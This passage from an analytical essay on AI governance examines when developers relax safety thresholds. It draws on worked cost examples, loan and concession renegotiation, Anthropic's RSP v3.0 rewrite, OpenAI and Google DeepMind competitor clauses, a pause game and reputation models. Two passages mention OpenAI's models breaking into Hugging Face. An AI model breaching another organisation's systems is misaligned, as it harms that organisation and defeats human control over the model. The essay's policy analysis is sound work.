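Under a firm rule, an unready company always has to wait. Preparing costs 40 and lowers the chance of being unready from 0.7 to 0.1, which saves the company 0.6 × 100 = 60 in expected delay costs, so it prepares. Its total expected cost is 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 50, and outsiders bear no cost.

Suppose the company turns out to be unready anyway. Delaying the release would cost 100 and allowing it would cost 80, so the rule-setter is tempted to relax the rule. If the company expects this, preparation saves it nothing, so it doesn't prepare. It is then unready 70% of the time, and outsiders bear an expected cost of 0.7 × 80 = 56.

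| Policy | Does the company prepare? | Cost to company | Cost to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm rule | Yes | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Rule always relaxed, as the company expects | No | 0 | 56 | 56 |
| Rule relaxed 40% of the time, as the company expects | No | 42 | 22.4 | 64.4 |
| Rule always relaxed, but the company expected a firm rule | Yes | 40 | 8 | 48 |

The last row has the lowest total because the company prepares for fear of a delay, and the rule-setter then waives the delay if the company is unlucky. This works only while the company wrongly expects the delay to be enforced, and a company that has seen it waived once may not expect that again.

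If the rule-setter relaxes the rule with probability p, preparing saves the company 60 × (1 − p), which exceeds 40 only if p is below one third. At 30%, the company still prepares, and the total cost is 49.4, slightly lower than under a firm rule. At 40%, the company stops preparing and the total rises to 64.4. On these numbers, that is worse than either a firm rule or always relaxing the rule, because the company doesn't prepare and still suffers many of the delays.

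### What the result depends on

The firm rule's advantage is only 6, and modest changes in the assumptions reverse it. With everything else unchanged, the firm rule has a lower total cost than constant relaxation only if the harm from an unready release is above about 71. At a harm of 60, constant relaxation has a total cost of 42, while the firm rule's is still 50. Above 100, a rule-setter who counts everyone's costs would choose the delay anyway, so there is no temptation to relax the rule. The argument for committing to a firm rule therefore applies only to harms between about 71 and 100, and people who estimate the harm differently may disagree about whether to adopt one.

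If a delay costs more than 160, the firm rule is worse than always relaxing the threshold, because even a well-prepared company is occasionally unready. The firm rule is also worse if preparation costs more than 46.

A firm rule helps only if preparation is also effective enough to justify its cost. Suppose preparation raises the chance of being ready only from 0.3 to 0.5. It then saves the company 20 in expected delay but costs 40, so the company doesn't prepare even under a firm rule. The total under that rule is 0.7 × 100 = 70, against 56 if the rule-setter always relaxes. A strict rule that nobody can meet causes delays without adding safeguards.

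The example's most important assumption is probably that the company bears none of the harm from releasing an unready model. If law or public anger made it pay about 67 for each such release, it would prepare even if it expected the rule-setter to relax the rule every time.

The reason for relaxing the rule also matters. Suppose there is an even chance of learning that the model is harmless, and the rule-setter relaxes the rule only in that case. The company again stops preparing, because half the time it won't need the safeguard. The expected loss from delays is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 = 35, compared with a total of 45 if it had prepared. Here the company prepares less because it expects a revision, and that is the right decision. The harm comes from relaxing a rule because the company isn't ready, when the danger hasn't changed.

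Finally, the example needs two different decision-makers. Somebody who counted all the costs and also chose the preparation would prepare, and relax the rule if unlucky, at a total cost of 48. At the other extreme, a company that sets its own rule and counts only its own costs would relax it whether outsiders stood to lose 80 or 800. Self-interest explains that choice, and the economics of time inconsistency adds little. An AI developer may fall between these cases, with leaders who care about outsiders but depend on engineers and product managers who have their own deadlines and watch what the leaders do when a safeguard is late.

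### Arguing instead of preparing

A company can also try to make relaxation more likely, for example by commissioning studies that make the model look safer or by arguing for a narrower definition. Raising the probability by 10 percentage points saves an unprepared company 0.7 × 100 × 0.1 = 7 in expected delay but saves a prepared one only 1, so the company that has done less work gains seven times as much from persuasion.

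Suppose a campaign costs 20 and raises the chance of relaxation from zero to 60%. If the company campaigns and doesn't prepare, it pays 20 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 100 = 48. Preparing instead would cost it 50, so it campaigns. Outsiders then bear 0.7 × 0.6 × 80 = 33.6, and the total cost rises from 50 to 81.6. This is a much bigger loss than in the original example, although the company saves only 2.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund see a similar danger in escape clauses, which let a developer suspend a commitment under certain conditions. They think that if Anthropic had kept its commitment to pause and then used its escape clause to go ahead, it would have had a perverse incentive to argue that its model added little risk, even when that wasn't true.

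Firm rules also distort evidence. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite he led, Karnofsky (2026) blames the severity of the old policy for the pressure inside Anthropic to find that its models lacked dangerous abilities. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He does not mention hope of a looser rule as a cause of this pressure.

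His account is therefore not evidence for moral hazard. If anything, it suggests that a company puts pressure on the tests when it expects a burdensome rule to hold, and on the rule's wording when it expects to change the rule. Removing the consequence should ease the pressure on the tests, which is why Karnofsky expects franker risk reports. But in its August 2026 report, written under the new policy, Anthropic did not tell the public how close its estimate was to the threshold. The company evidently still had reasons to prefer the less alarming description, even though no automatic pause depended on it.

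### Loans and infrastructure concessions

AI thresholds are too new for good statistics on how expected revision changes behaviour, but contracts that the parties often renegotiate have a longer record. Many business loans contain covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on total debt. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can demand early repayment. Like a capability threshold, a covenant uses something measurable to stand in for a danger.

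Michael Roberts and Amir Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of Financial Contracts*, examined 1,000 credit agreements between financial institutions and listed American companies. Borrowers and lenders renegotiated more than 90% of the long-term agreements before they were due to end, often early and with large changes to the amount, price or length of the loan. The main causes were new information about the borrower's credit, collateral and investment opportunities, and changes in financial markets; distress or default was rarely the cause.

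This is strong evidence that frequent revision can be healthy, because banks continue to lend even though everybody in this market can expect the terms to change. But a borrower needs consent from the lender, which bears the loss if the loan goes bad and can refuse or ask for something in return. In another paper of the same year, *Control Rights and Capital Structure*, Roberts and Sufi found that lenders raised interest rates and reduced credit after borrowers broke covenants, and that net borrowing fell sharply and stayed low. In the terms of the worked example, relaxation is likely, but the unready company has to give something up in return.

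Neither paper measures how careful the borrowers would have been if they had expected no renegotiation, so their evidence about moral hazard is indirect. The comparison with AI is also incomplete, because outsiders whom a dangerous model might harm don't negotiate with the developer and can't charge it for a waiver.

Infrastructure concessions went less well. In a concession, a government lets a private company build or run something like a water system or a toll road, usually for decades. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (J. Luis Guasch, World Bank, 2004) covers about 1,000 concessions awarded in Latin America and the Caribbean between the mid-1980s and 2000. The parties had renegotiated roughly 30% of them, including over half of those in transport and about three quarters of those in water, on average just over two years after the award.

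The operating companies asked for most of these renegotiations and often benefited from them. Prices rose in about 60% of cases, and in more than 60% the company was allowed to postpone promised investments. Guasch concluded that some bidders had made offers they could not keep, expecting to improve the terms once the government depended on them. Renegotiation was also far more common where no regulator existed when the government awarded the contract.

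That is close to moral hazard. A contract meant to last decades should not need renegotiating in its first two years, so the short interval makes innocent explanations less likely, though it doesn't rule them out. Several countries in the region had severe currency crises in this period, which could ruin an honest company's plans. Guasch accepted that some renegotiation is desirable because nobody can write a complete contract for such a long period. The link with missing regulators is a correlation, and countries without regulators may have differed in other ways.

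Concession companies also had a motive to make ambitious promises that AI developers mostly lack, because they had to outbid rivals to win the contract. A developer can gain from an ambitious safety promise too, through recruitment, reputation or lighter regulation, but the gain is harder to trace. The party that has to decide is in a similar position in both cases. A government can't easily shut down a city's water supply while it looks for a new operator, so it gives in. A developer's board may feel similarly trapped when a finished model is waiting and competitors are about to release theirs.

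### Thresholds as a forcing function

Anthropic calls its policy a forcing function, meaning that its thresholds push it to build safeguards. Its main evidence comes from its own work to guard against biological weapons. In the February 2026 announcement of its new policy, Anthropic reported that the need to meet its ASL-3 standard had led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers. It added that it had met the standard at reasonable cost and that other companies had since built similar classifiers.

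According to Karnofsky, engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partners who sold access to the models applied the same rules. Many of these people were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. He believes that without something like the policy, some would have made jailbreak resistance a priority and others wouldn't, and the result would have been weak. He is unsure whether the achievement was worth the effort.

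This account fits the worked example badly, because few people seem to have expected the ultimate penalty. Karnofsky doubts that any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Williams and Freund also thought that Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If the staff agreed, they put the probability of relaxation well above one third. In the example, that belief would have led them not to prepare, but they did prepare.

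The most likely explanation is that missing a public target hurts even when no delay follows. Karnofsky writes that the original idea relied on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment, and that this could work without ironclad commitments. Managers may also be annoyed, and performance reviews may suffer. In the example, these penalties would have to reach about 67 to replace the threat of delay entirely, or less if some chance of a delay remains. Some staff probably also cared about preventing harm for its own sake, which the example leaves out.

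The policy had a weaker effect on security. Karnofsky credits it with increasing Anthropic's efforts, especially on limiting how much data can leave its systems, which makes a large model harder to copy. But he worries that this focus took attention away from many small improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it had to stop technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met even without the data limits.

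That disagreement affects how to interpret the May 2025 amendment, in which Anthropic excluded more insiders from the standard. If Anthropic couldn't stop skilled insiders, it appears to have relaxed the rule partly because it wasn't ready, though its stated argument about the threat could still be correct.

The forcing function failed in its best test, which was preparation for the next level, ASL-4. People inside and outside Anthropic generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would reach the corresponding capabilities within two years. Yet according to Karnofsky, the urgency that had driven preparation for ASL-3 was gone. The company could either attempt long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope it would not have to meet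 the requirements soon.

He says the goals were unachievable without a pause that might last years. This matches the version of the example in which preparation hardly raises the chance of being ready, so even a firm rule leads to no preparation. But the expectation of revision could also have kept people from preparing. By February 2026 he had been pushing to change the policy for about a year, which was much of the period when this preparation should have happened. Staff who knew about that effort had a good reason not to start on a requirement that might soon be dropped. The public evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, and both may be true.

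Karnofsky concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and compares this to a runner who goes faster when aiming for a personal best than for a world record. Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap follows that idea, with public goals and no promise to delay a model if the company misses one. Anthropic's early success with its jailbreak-finding goal is encouraging, but achievable goals also require less, so a developer could meet every one and still lack the safeguards its next model needs.

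He also raises an objection to the whole case for firmness. If he had known that people would treat any loosening as dishonourable, he writes, he would have proposed a far less ambitious policy in 2023. Companies that expect to be held to every word may promise very little, and outsiders can't see which commitments they left out of the first draft. Even so, a modest rule that staff believe in may lead to more preparation than an ambitious one they expect to change.

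None of this shows how much safeguard work would have happened without thresholds, because there is no good comparison case. Anthropic sees other companies' classifiers as a sign of its influence, but developers might equally have built such filters anyway to avoid scandal or legal trouble. The main witness helped design the policy, though his praise of the classifiers is easier to believe because he criticizes the policy's effect on security and ASL-4.

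A better test is possible within a single company. Anthropic's ASL-3 rules required strong protection for a few topics and left others to ordinary judgment, so the company could compare how its defences improved on each. It could also publish how much staff time and money went into each safeguard before and after the February 2026 rewrite. If spending on security against state attackers fell once the firm requirement became a recommendation, that would suggest the old threshold had kept spending higher. The comparison would be imperfect because the Hugging Face breach that July gave every developer another reason to spend more on security.

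## Revising because competitors do not hold back

Anthropic justified its February 2026 rewrite mainly by pointing to other companies. One executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Any developer can make this argument without learning anything new about its own models.

### The argument in version 3.0

Anthropic argues that the danger to the public depends on what all AI developers do, not just one. Its earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. But if Anthropic paused to build a safeguard while others went ahead without it, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research. An unconditional promise to pause could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged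 that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. In 2023 it had hoped that models reaching a threshold would provide evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't establish that the risk was high. Government had also shifted its attention to competitiveness and growth. Finally, some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had described its highest security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible".

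That last reason has little to do with competitors. If nobody can build a safeguard yet, a company that has promised to wait for it must wait even if it has no rivals. The pause would last until the safeguard could be built, and competition would determine how much the company lost by waiting.

### What changed and what stayed

According to Williams and Freund, the main change is that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same, or if it has a clear lead. It used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Security against state-backed thieves, roughly RAND's SL4 standard, is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also stopped promising an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job. It removed nuclear and radiological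 weapons from the policy without saying why, and the argument about competitors doesn't explain their removal.

The revision loosened what Anthropic would have to do for more capable models in the future. It did not lower any protection already in place. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, and for novel weapons it promised protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses.

Anthropic replaced the general promise to pause with three commitments, set out in Appendix A of the policy, that depend on what its competitors do.

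| Situation | Evidence required | Promise | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
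| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could add it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these covers the case that worries Anthropic most, in which it is roughly level with its competitors and at least one of them is careless. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment, because that commitment requires evidence covering all of them.

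The term "highly capable" narrows the commitments further because it refers to the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic said in August it had not reached. As long as Anthropic maintains that it has not crossed that threshold and is not about to, neither promise to delay applies, even to a model that would be very useful for making weapons. In April, Anthropic added that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but did not specify any.

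### Whether one company's pause slows the others

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He expects that if Anthropic paused alone under present political conditions, it would look deluded and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also thinks a company is more persuasive in calling for a general slowdown when it is winning. Fudan University reports that Anthropic argued similarly in another 2026 report, where it proposed a coordinated slowdown and said that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less.

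Holding back may still slow competitors somewhat. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies distil American models and could steal American methods, so slower American progress would slow them as well. That argument applies to a slowdown across the whole American industry. If only Anthropic stopped, followers could copy OpenAI instead.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a safety-minded company accelerates the field by being ahead. If so, slowing down should relieve some of the pressure on others. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, but he wants the industry to slow down.

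OpenAI and Anthropic both held back on their own in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety during its August pause. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, at what it later called a real competitive cost. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

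None of these cases shows that a rival slowed down in response. They do suggest that a company can pause briefly without losing its position, since OpenAI was releasing another Critical model by early November. The collective-action argument depends heavily on the length of the pause. A company with a six-month lead can stop for nearly six months and still be ahead, but it would probably lose its position if it paused for several years. Anthropic's old policy might have required a pause that long. But Anthropic could have replaced it with a promise to pause for up to, say, three months whenever a required safeguard was missing, and most of its argument would not have applied to that promise.

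Karnofsky would probably answer that even a short pause may come at the wrong moment. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but has little confidence that anyone can define them in advance. That doubt is a stronger reason to keep the promise small than to make no promise at all for the case in which rivals are careless.

### Whether a lead buys safety

Anthropic also assumes that the world is safer with a careful company at the front. Amodei says such a company can influence its competitors through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then often become interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect. The spread of classifiers against biological weapons may be an example of this influence.

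Amodei says a company has more influence of this kind when it leads, but acknowledges in a footnote that it keeps some when it doesn't. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes the footnote's point as a reason not to race for first place. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself, and he considers even its best safety practices woefully inadequate.

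Safety research is a better reason to stay near the front, because some failures appear only in the most capable models. But a company can study a model without releasing it, and may not need to be first to find such failures. A lead also reduces risk only if the company eventually uses it to slow down. Anthropic promises this in the first row of the table, the most valuable part of Appendix A. However, the promise takes effect only if there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, and it ends when a rival catches up. Such evidence will be hard to find when the leading companies are a few months apart.

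The belief that one's own company should lead is also convenient for managers, because acting on it means doing what investors would want anyway. The managers of a less careful company could believe it just as sincerely.

### What people expected in 2023

METR anticipated the competitive problem in its original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, by asking what would happen if cautious companies slowed down and others rushed ahead. METR suggested an escape clause for a company that believed its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company could then continue in some cases, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay from the same period, also held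 that voluntary action by companies was not enough.

Anthropic's first policy had a narrow clause of this kind. According to Williams and Freund, it covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened it to cover any developer that had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements while making the case to the US government for regulation. The promise to pause had therefore been conditional from the start, but the condition was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

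Karnofsky writes that the revision was mainly a response to design flaws, and he does not claim that competition was a new discovery. One of the flaws was hard to foresee. METR's clause depended on a company knowing when its work had become dangerous. Anthropic's evidence on biology was too ambiguous for it to know this, and a company in that position can't honestly make the declaration that METR wanted.

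This justifies rewriting the escape clause, but not removing the pause. Anthropic could have kept the pause as its default and required itself to make a more modest statement when using the clause, that it could no longer show its models to be safe. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the clause. He rejected the idea because it would have left staff with two incompatible plans, and because a last-minute exception would have taught other developers that they could scrap commitments when they became inconvenient. He is right that an early revision looks better than a late one. But both objections apply only to leaving the old text unchanged, and Anthropic could have rewritten the clause in February when it rewrote everything else.

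### When every company makes the marginal risk argument

The marginal risk argument is that a model adds little to the danger from rivals' models. Each company can be right about this for its own model, and the result can still be bad for all of them if they all act on it.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% if every AI model has good safeguards. One unprotected model raises it to 10%, because attackers need only one, and each further unprotected model adds half a percentage point. If five companies all release unprotected models, the risk is 12%. Each company can correctly say that it would lower the risk by only half a point if it alone added safeguards. Those five reductions sum to 2.5 points, but together the companies have added 11, so 8.5 points of the added risk are missing from every company's calculation.

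The argument is much weaker for accidents and loss of control, because one company's accident doesn't make another's less likely. Suppose each of the five companies has an independent 2% chance of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one company eliminates its own risk, that falls to 7.8%, even if its rivals change nothing. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, careless training at other companies would not have made the breach any less serious. A developer that relies on marginal risk therefore needs to say which kind of danger it means.

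Anthropic limits its own use of the argument. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. Further requirements apply if it also judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements are useful, but the comparison with competitors becomes compulsory only once Anthropic has judged the industry's risk to be high, and Anthropic says that evidence about risk is often too ambiguous for such a judgment.

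### A game for two companies

A simple game shows when promises between competitors can work. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for each company, with A's number first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 or 5 |
| A continues | 3 or 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose first that a company continuing alone gets 3. If A expects B to pause, A does better by pausing too (4 instead of 3). If A expects B to continue, A does better by continuing (2 instead of 0). The companies can therefore move from 2 each to 4 each by promising to pause if the other does, and neither then gains by leaving the agreement. They still need enough trust to pause. If p is the probability that B pauses, A expects 4p from pausing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from continuing, so pausing is better only if p is above two thirds.

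In this version, an unconditional promise also works, because if A binds itself to pause, B prefers to pause too. Anthropic's argument against unconditional promises therefore holds only if the rival would gain by continuing alone.

Suppose instead that a company continuing alone gets 5. Each company now does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If A binds itself to pause, B continues and A gets 0, as Anthropic fears. A conditional promise isn't enough either, because B can agree to pause, continue in secret and get 5 instead of 4. B will keep the agreement only if the expected penalty for cheating is more than 1, so with a penalty of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than a quarter of violations.

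Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests why continuing while others hold back may be very valuable. About 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and American companies and policymakers feared that a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead. Yet some of OpenAI's technical staff were calling for a coordinated slowdown.

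Karnofsky does not think today's situation is a prisoner's dilemma. In both versions of the game, each company would rather have everyone pause than have everyone continue. But a rival that sees every pause as an opportunity may prefer that everyone continue. In that case, no promise from Anthropic would change the rival's behaviour, and only a government could. That would support his decision to drop the unilateral commitment, but nobody can check whether the companies he has in mind are like this because he does not name them.

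The game also gives a company that pauses alone a payoff of 0, which is too low for a pause of a few weeks. If that company instead gets 2.5 and the one that continues gets 3, each company does better by pausing, whether or not the other pauses.

Adding more companies makes cooperation harder. If five rivals each have an independent 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all five pause is 59%. If one holdout is enough to prevent the cooperative outcome, that is below the two-thirds chance needed in the first version.

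### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its safeguard requirements for a High or Critical capability if another developer releases a system with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

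This clause is closer to Anthropic's old footnote than to Appendix A, because OpenAI starts from its full requirements and needs a reason to lower them. The public notice is valuable because it prevents a silent change. The minimum level of protection is less reassuring, because OpenAI has to stay above the developer that triggered the clause, which by definition has weak safeguards. The least careful company therefore determines how far the others may lower their safeguards. The condition about overall risk is a form of the marginal risk argument and has the same flaw if several companies use it at once. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause.

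Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 has broader wording. Google DeepMind describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one company adopts them, and says that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. Anthropic drew the same distinction between company plans and industry recommendations a year later. But Google DeepMind did not specify what a rival would have to do to release it from its commitments, or how much protection it would keep. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

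### Why rivals' conduct is hard to check

To apply any of these clauses, a developer has to know how capable its competitors' models are and how well they are safeguarded. Karnofsky writes that it is very hard for Anthropic to know the state of its competitors' safeguards, and to a significant extent even their models' abilities, especially for models still in training or in internal use. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI says that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

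Missing evidence has opposite effects at the two companies. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been careless before it lowers its safeguards, so if it can't find out, the safeguards should stay. Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence before it has to delay, so without it, the company may continue. Karnofsky explicitly rejects promising to pause without evidence that competitors are being careful, since such a promise could commit Anthropic to something very costly that nobody thinks is a good idea. That worry is reasonable, but it means Anthropic's promises to delay are least likely to apply when companies are most secretive. Anthropic also has little reason to look hard for evidence that would oblige it to stop.

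OpenAI's rule is safer as written, but OpenAI decides for itself what counts as rigorous confirmation. A competitor's safety report might not settle the question. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game, and outsiders can't easily tell a strong safeguard from a well-described one.

Companies could make checking easier by disclosing more. Karnofsky says that if Anthropic obtained strong assurance against harm from misaligned AI, it would expect to publish the evidence or offer it privately to the relevant parties. OpenAI has begun publishing its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has proposed using it in shared limits. Perplexity would help rivals compare capabilities, but it doesn't measure safeguards.

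An agreement with inspections and penalties would address the problem more directly, but it carries an antitrust risk in the United States. Lawfare describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told and pause work on similar models until defined safety thresholds are met. A company that pauses on its own has little to fear, because there is no agreement to challenge. The risk depends on how much commitment the scheme requires. If continuing alone has a payoff of 5, companies need a binding arrangement, which they may hesitate to make without a government's approval.

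## What revision costs in credibility

Conditional promises between competitors work only if each company believes the other. In the first version of the game above, pausing was worthwhile for a company only if it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would pause too. A developer that has relaxed its own rules may find it harder to convince a rival that it will pause.

Credibility is the degree to which others expect a developer to keep a commitment when doing so requires a sacrifice. It differs from approval, since someone can think a developer was right to drop a rule and still have less confidence that it will keep the next one.

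A developer's audiences lose confidence at different times and for different reasons. Staff usually know first. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who said that staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, more than a year before its release. Employees who had joined because of the old policy had time to object, while outsiders learned of the change when Anthropic announced it. Rival developers care mainly about whether a promise would hold after they had slowed down in return. Regulators treat company policies partly as trials of future law, so for them a revision is also evidence about whether a requirement is workable. Most of the public sees only headlines, and according to thezvi almost all mainstream coverage of version 3.0 presented it as a retreat from Anthropic's core safety promises.

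### Reputation in place of enforcement

A developer can legally rewrite a voluntary threshold, so the main penalty is that people trust the developer less afterwards. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) examines how far such a penalty can replace enforcement. In its example, a government promises low inflation. If people believe the promise, the government can gain by breaking it, because unexpected inflation lowers unemployment and reduces the real value of public debt.

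In the model, the government's loss in each period is (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures how much inflation hurts and b measures how much a surprise helps. A government that nobody trusts chooses π = b/a. People expect this, so there is no surprise and the loss is b²/2a. If the government promises zero inflation and keeps its promise, the loss is 0. If it breaks the promise while people still believe it, it gains b²/2a. In the next period people expect high inflation and the government loses b²/2a, after which they trust it again.

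The gain and the penalty are equal, but the penalty comes later. If the government values next period's losses at a fraction q of today's, the penalty is worth only q × b²/2a, so the government is better off breaking a promise of zero inflation. People know this and don't believe the promise. They may believe a less ambitious one, because the government has less to gain by breaking it. Under these equations, the lowest inflation rate the government can credibly promise is (1 − q)/(1 + q) times the rate when people distrust it. That is about 5% of the distrusted rate if q is 0.9, and a third if q is 0.5.

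A developer that expects the next two years to decide the race in AI has a low q, since it cares little about its reputation after that. On this model, outsiders should believe only its modest promises, even if the ambitious ones sound sincere. The penalty for breaking a promise also depends on how long people stay distrustful. Barro and Gordon assume distrust lasts one period, but acknowledge that other lengths are possible. If it lasted longer, stricter promises would be credible.

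### What one loosening tells an observer

In that model everybody knows what the government wants. Outsiders are much less sure what an AI developer wants, and have to infer it from what the company does. *Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1984, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1985) builds this kind of uncertainty into a model of government policy. The uncertainty could explain why an attempt to bring inflation down may cause a recession. If people expect the government to give in, a recession can follow even when the government means what it says.

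*Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Barro, 1986) describes two types of policymaker, one committed to low inflation and one not. When inflation is low, people think it more likely that their policymaker is committed. The uncommitted type therefore has a reason to keep inflation low for a while before eventually switching to high inflation.

An invented example shows how the same reasoning applies to thresholds. An observer is 60% confident that a developer is evidence-led, meaning it revises its rules only when the evidence supports doing so, and 40% confident that it is an opportunist. An evidence-led developer loosens a rule near a release with probability 0.2, because the evidence sometimes happens to arrive then. An opportunist does so with probability 0.8. The observer can't judge the evidence and sees only that the developer has loosened a rule near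 a release.

By Bayes' rule, the observer's confidence after one loosening is (0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8), or about 27%. A second loosening cuts it to about 9%. The table shows how the result changes with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Chance that an evidence-led developer loosens | Chance that an opportunist loosens | Confidence after one loosening | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
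| The developer decides alone | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27% | 9% |
| An outside body must approve | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50% | 40% |
| The original rules were often too strict | 0.5 | 0.8 | 48% | 37% |
| Hardly anyone could keep the rule | 0.8 | 0.9 | 57% | 54% |

Outside approval helps because it stops most of an opportunist's attempts to loosen a threshold. As a result, the observer learns less about the developer's character from both good and bad behaviour. When the developer decides alone, a release without loosening raises the observer's confidence in the developer from 60% to 86%. With outside approval, the same release raises it only to 63%, because an opportunist would usually also have released without loosening the threshold.

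But the observer also has less need to know the developer's character. After one loosening, the expected chance that the developer will loosen a rule at the next release rises from 44% to 64% if it decides alone, but only from 24% to 25% if an outside body must approve. A developer that gives up the power to revise alone therefore loses much less credibility when it revises. This assumes that the outside body approves every revision the evidence supports and is hard to pressure.

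The third row reflects the earlier point that even honest reviewers may mostly loosen rules. Each loosening is then weaker evidence of a developer's motives, and critics who count loosenings without allowing for this will be too harsh. Barro's point about imitation favours the developer less often. An opportunist may keep every easy promise in order to be believed about a hard one, so a clean record on early thresholds may be little evidence of how a developer will treat later ones.

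Anthropic's May 2025 amendment on insiders, made eight days before a release, fits the first row closely. Version 3.0 fits it less well because Anthropic made that change before any model had forced it to pause. Even thezvi, who thinks the company broke its promises, gave it credit for saying so in advance instead of quietly changing the policy just before a release.

### A promise or a plan

Revising a rule damages credibility only if people expected the rule to last. The main dispute is whether they had good reason to expect this of Anthropic's 2023 policy. Both sides can cite the same sentence, in which Anthropic announced "a public commitment to a concrete framework" and added that the framework "will evolve over time".

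The case for reading the policy as a promise is strong. Anthropic wrote that it would pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for its models. It committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, and described the main requirements for ASL-3 as "difficult, binding constraints". In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not measure the danger of its own models against what rivals' language models could already do, because dangerous models elsewhere did not make its own acceptable. That comes close to rejecting the marginal risk argument two and a half years before version 3.0.

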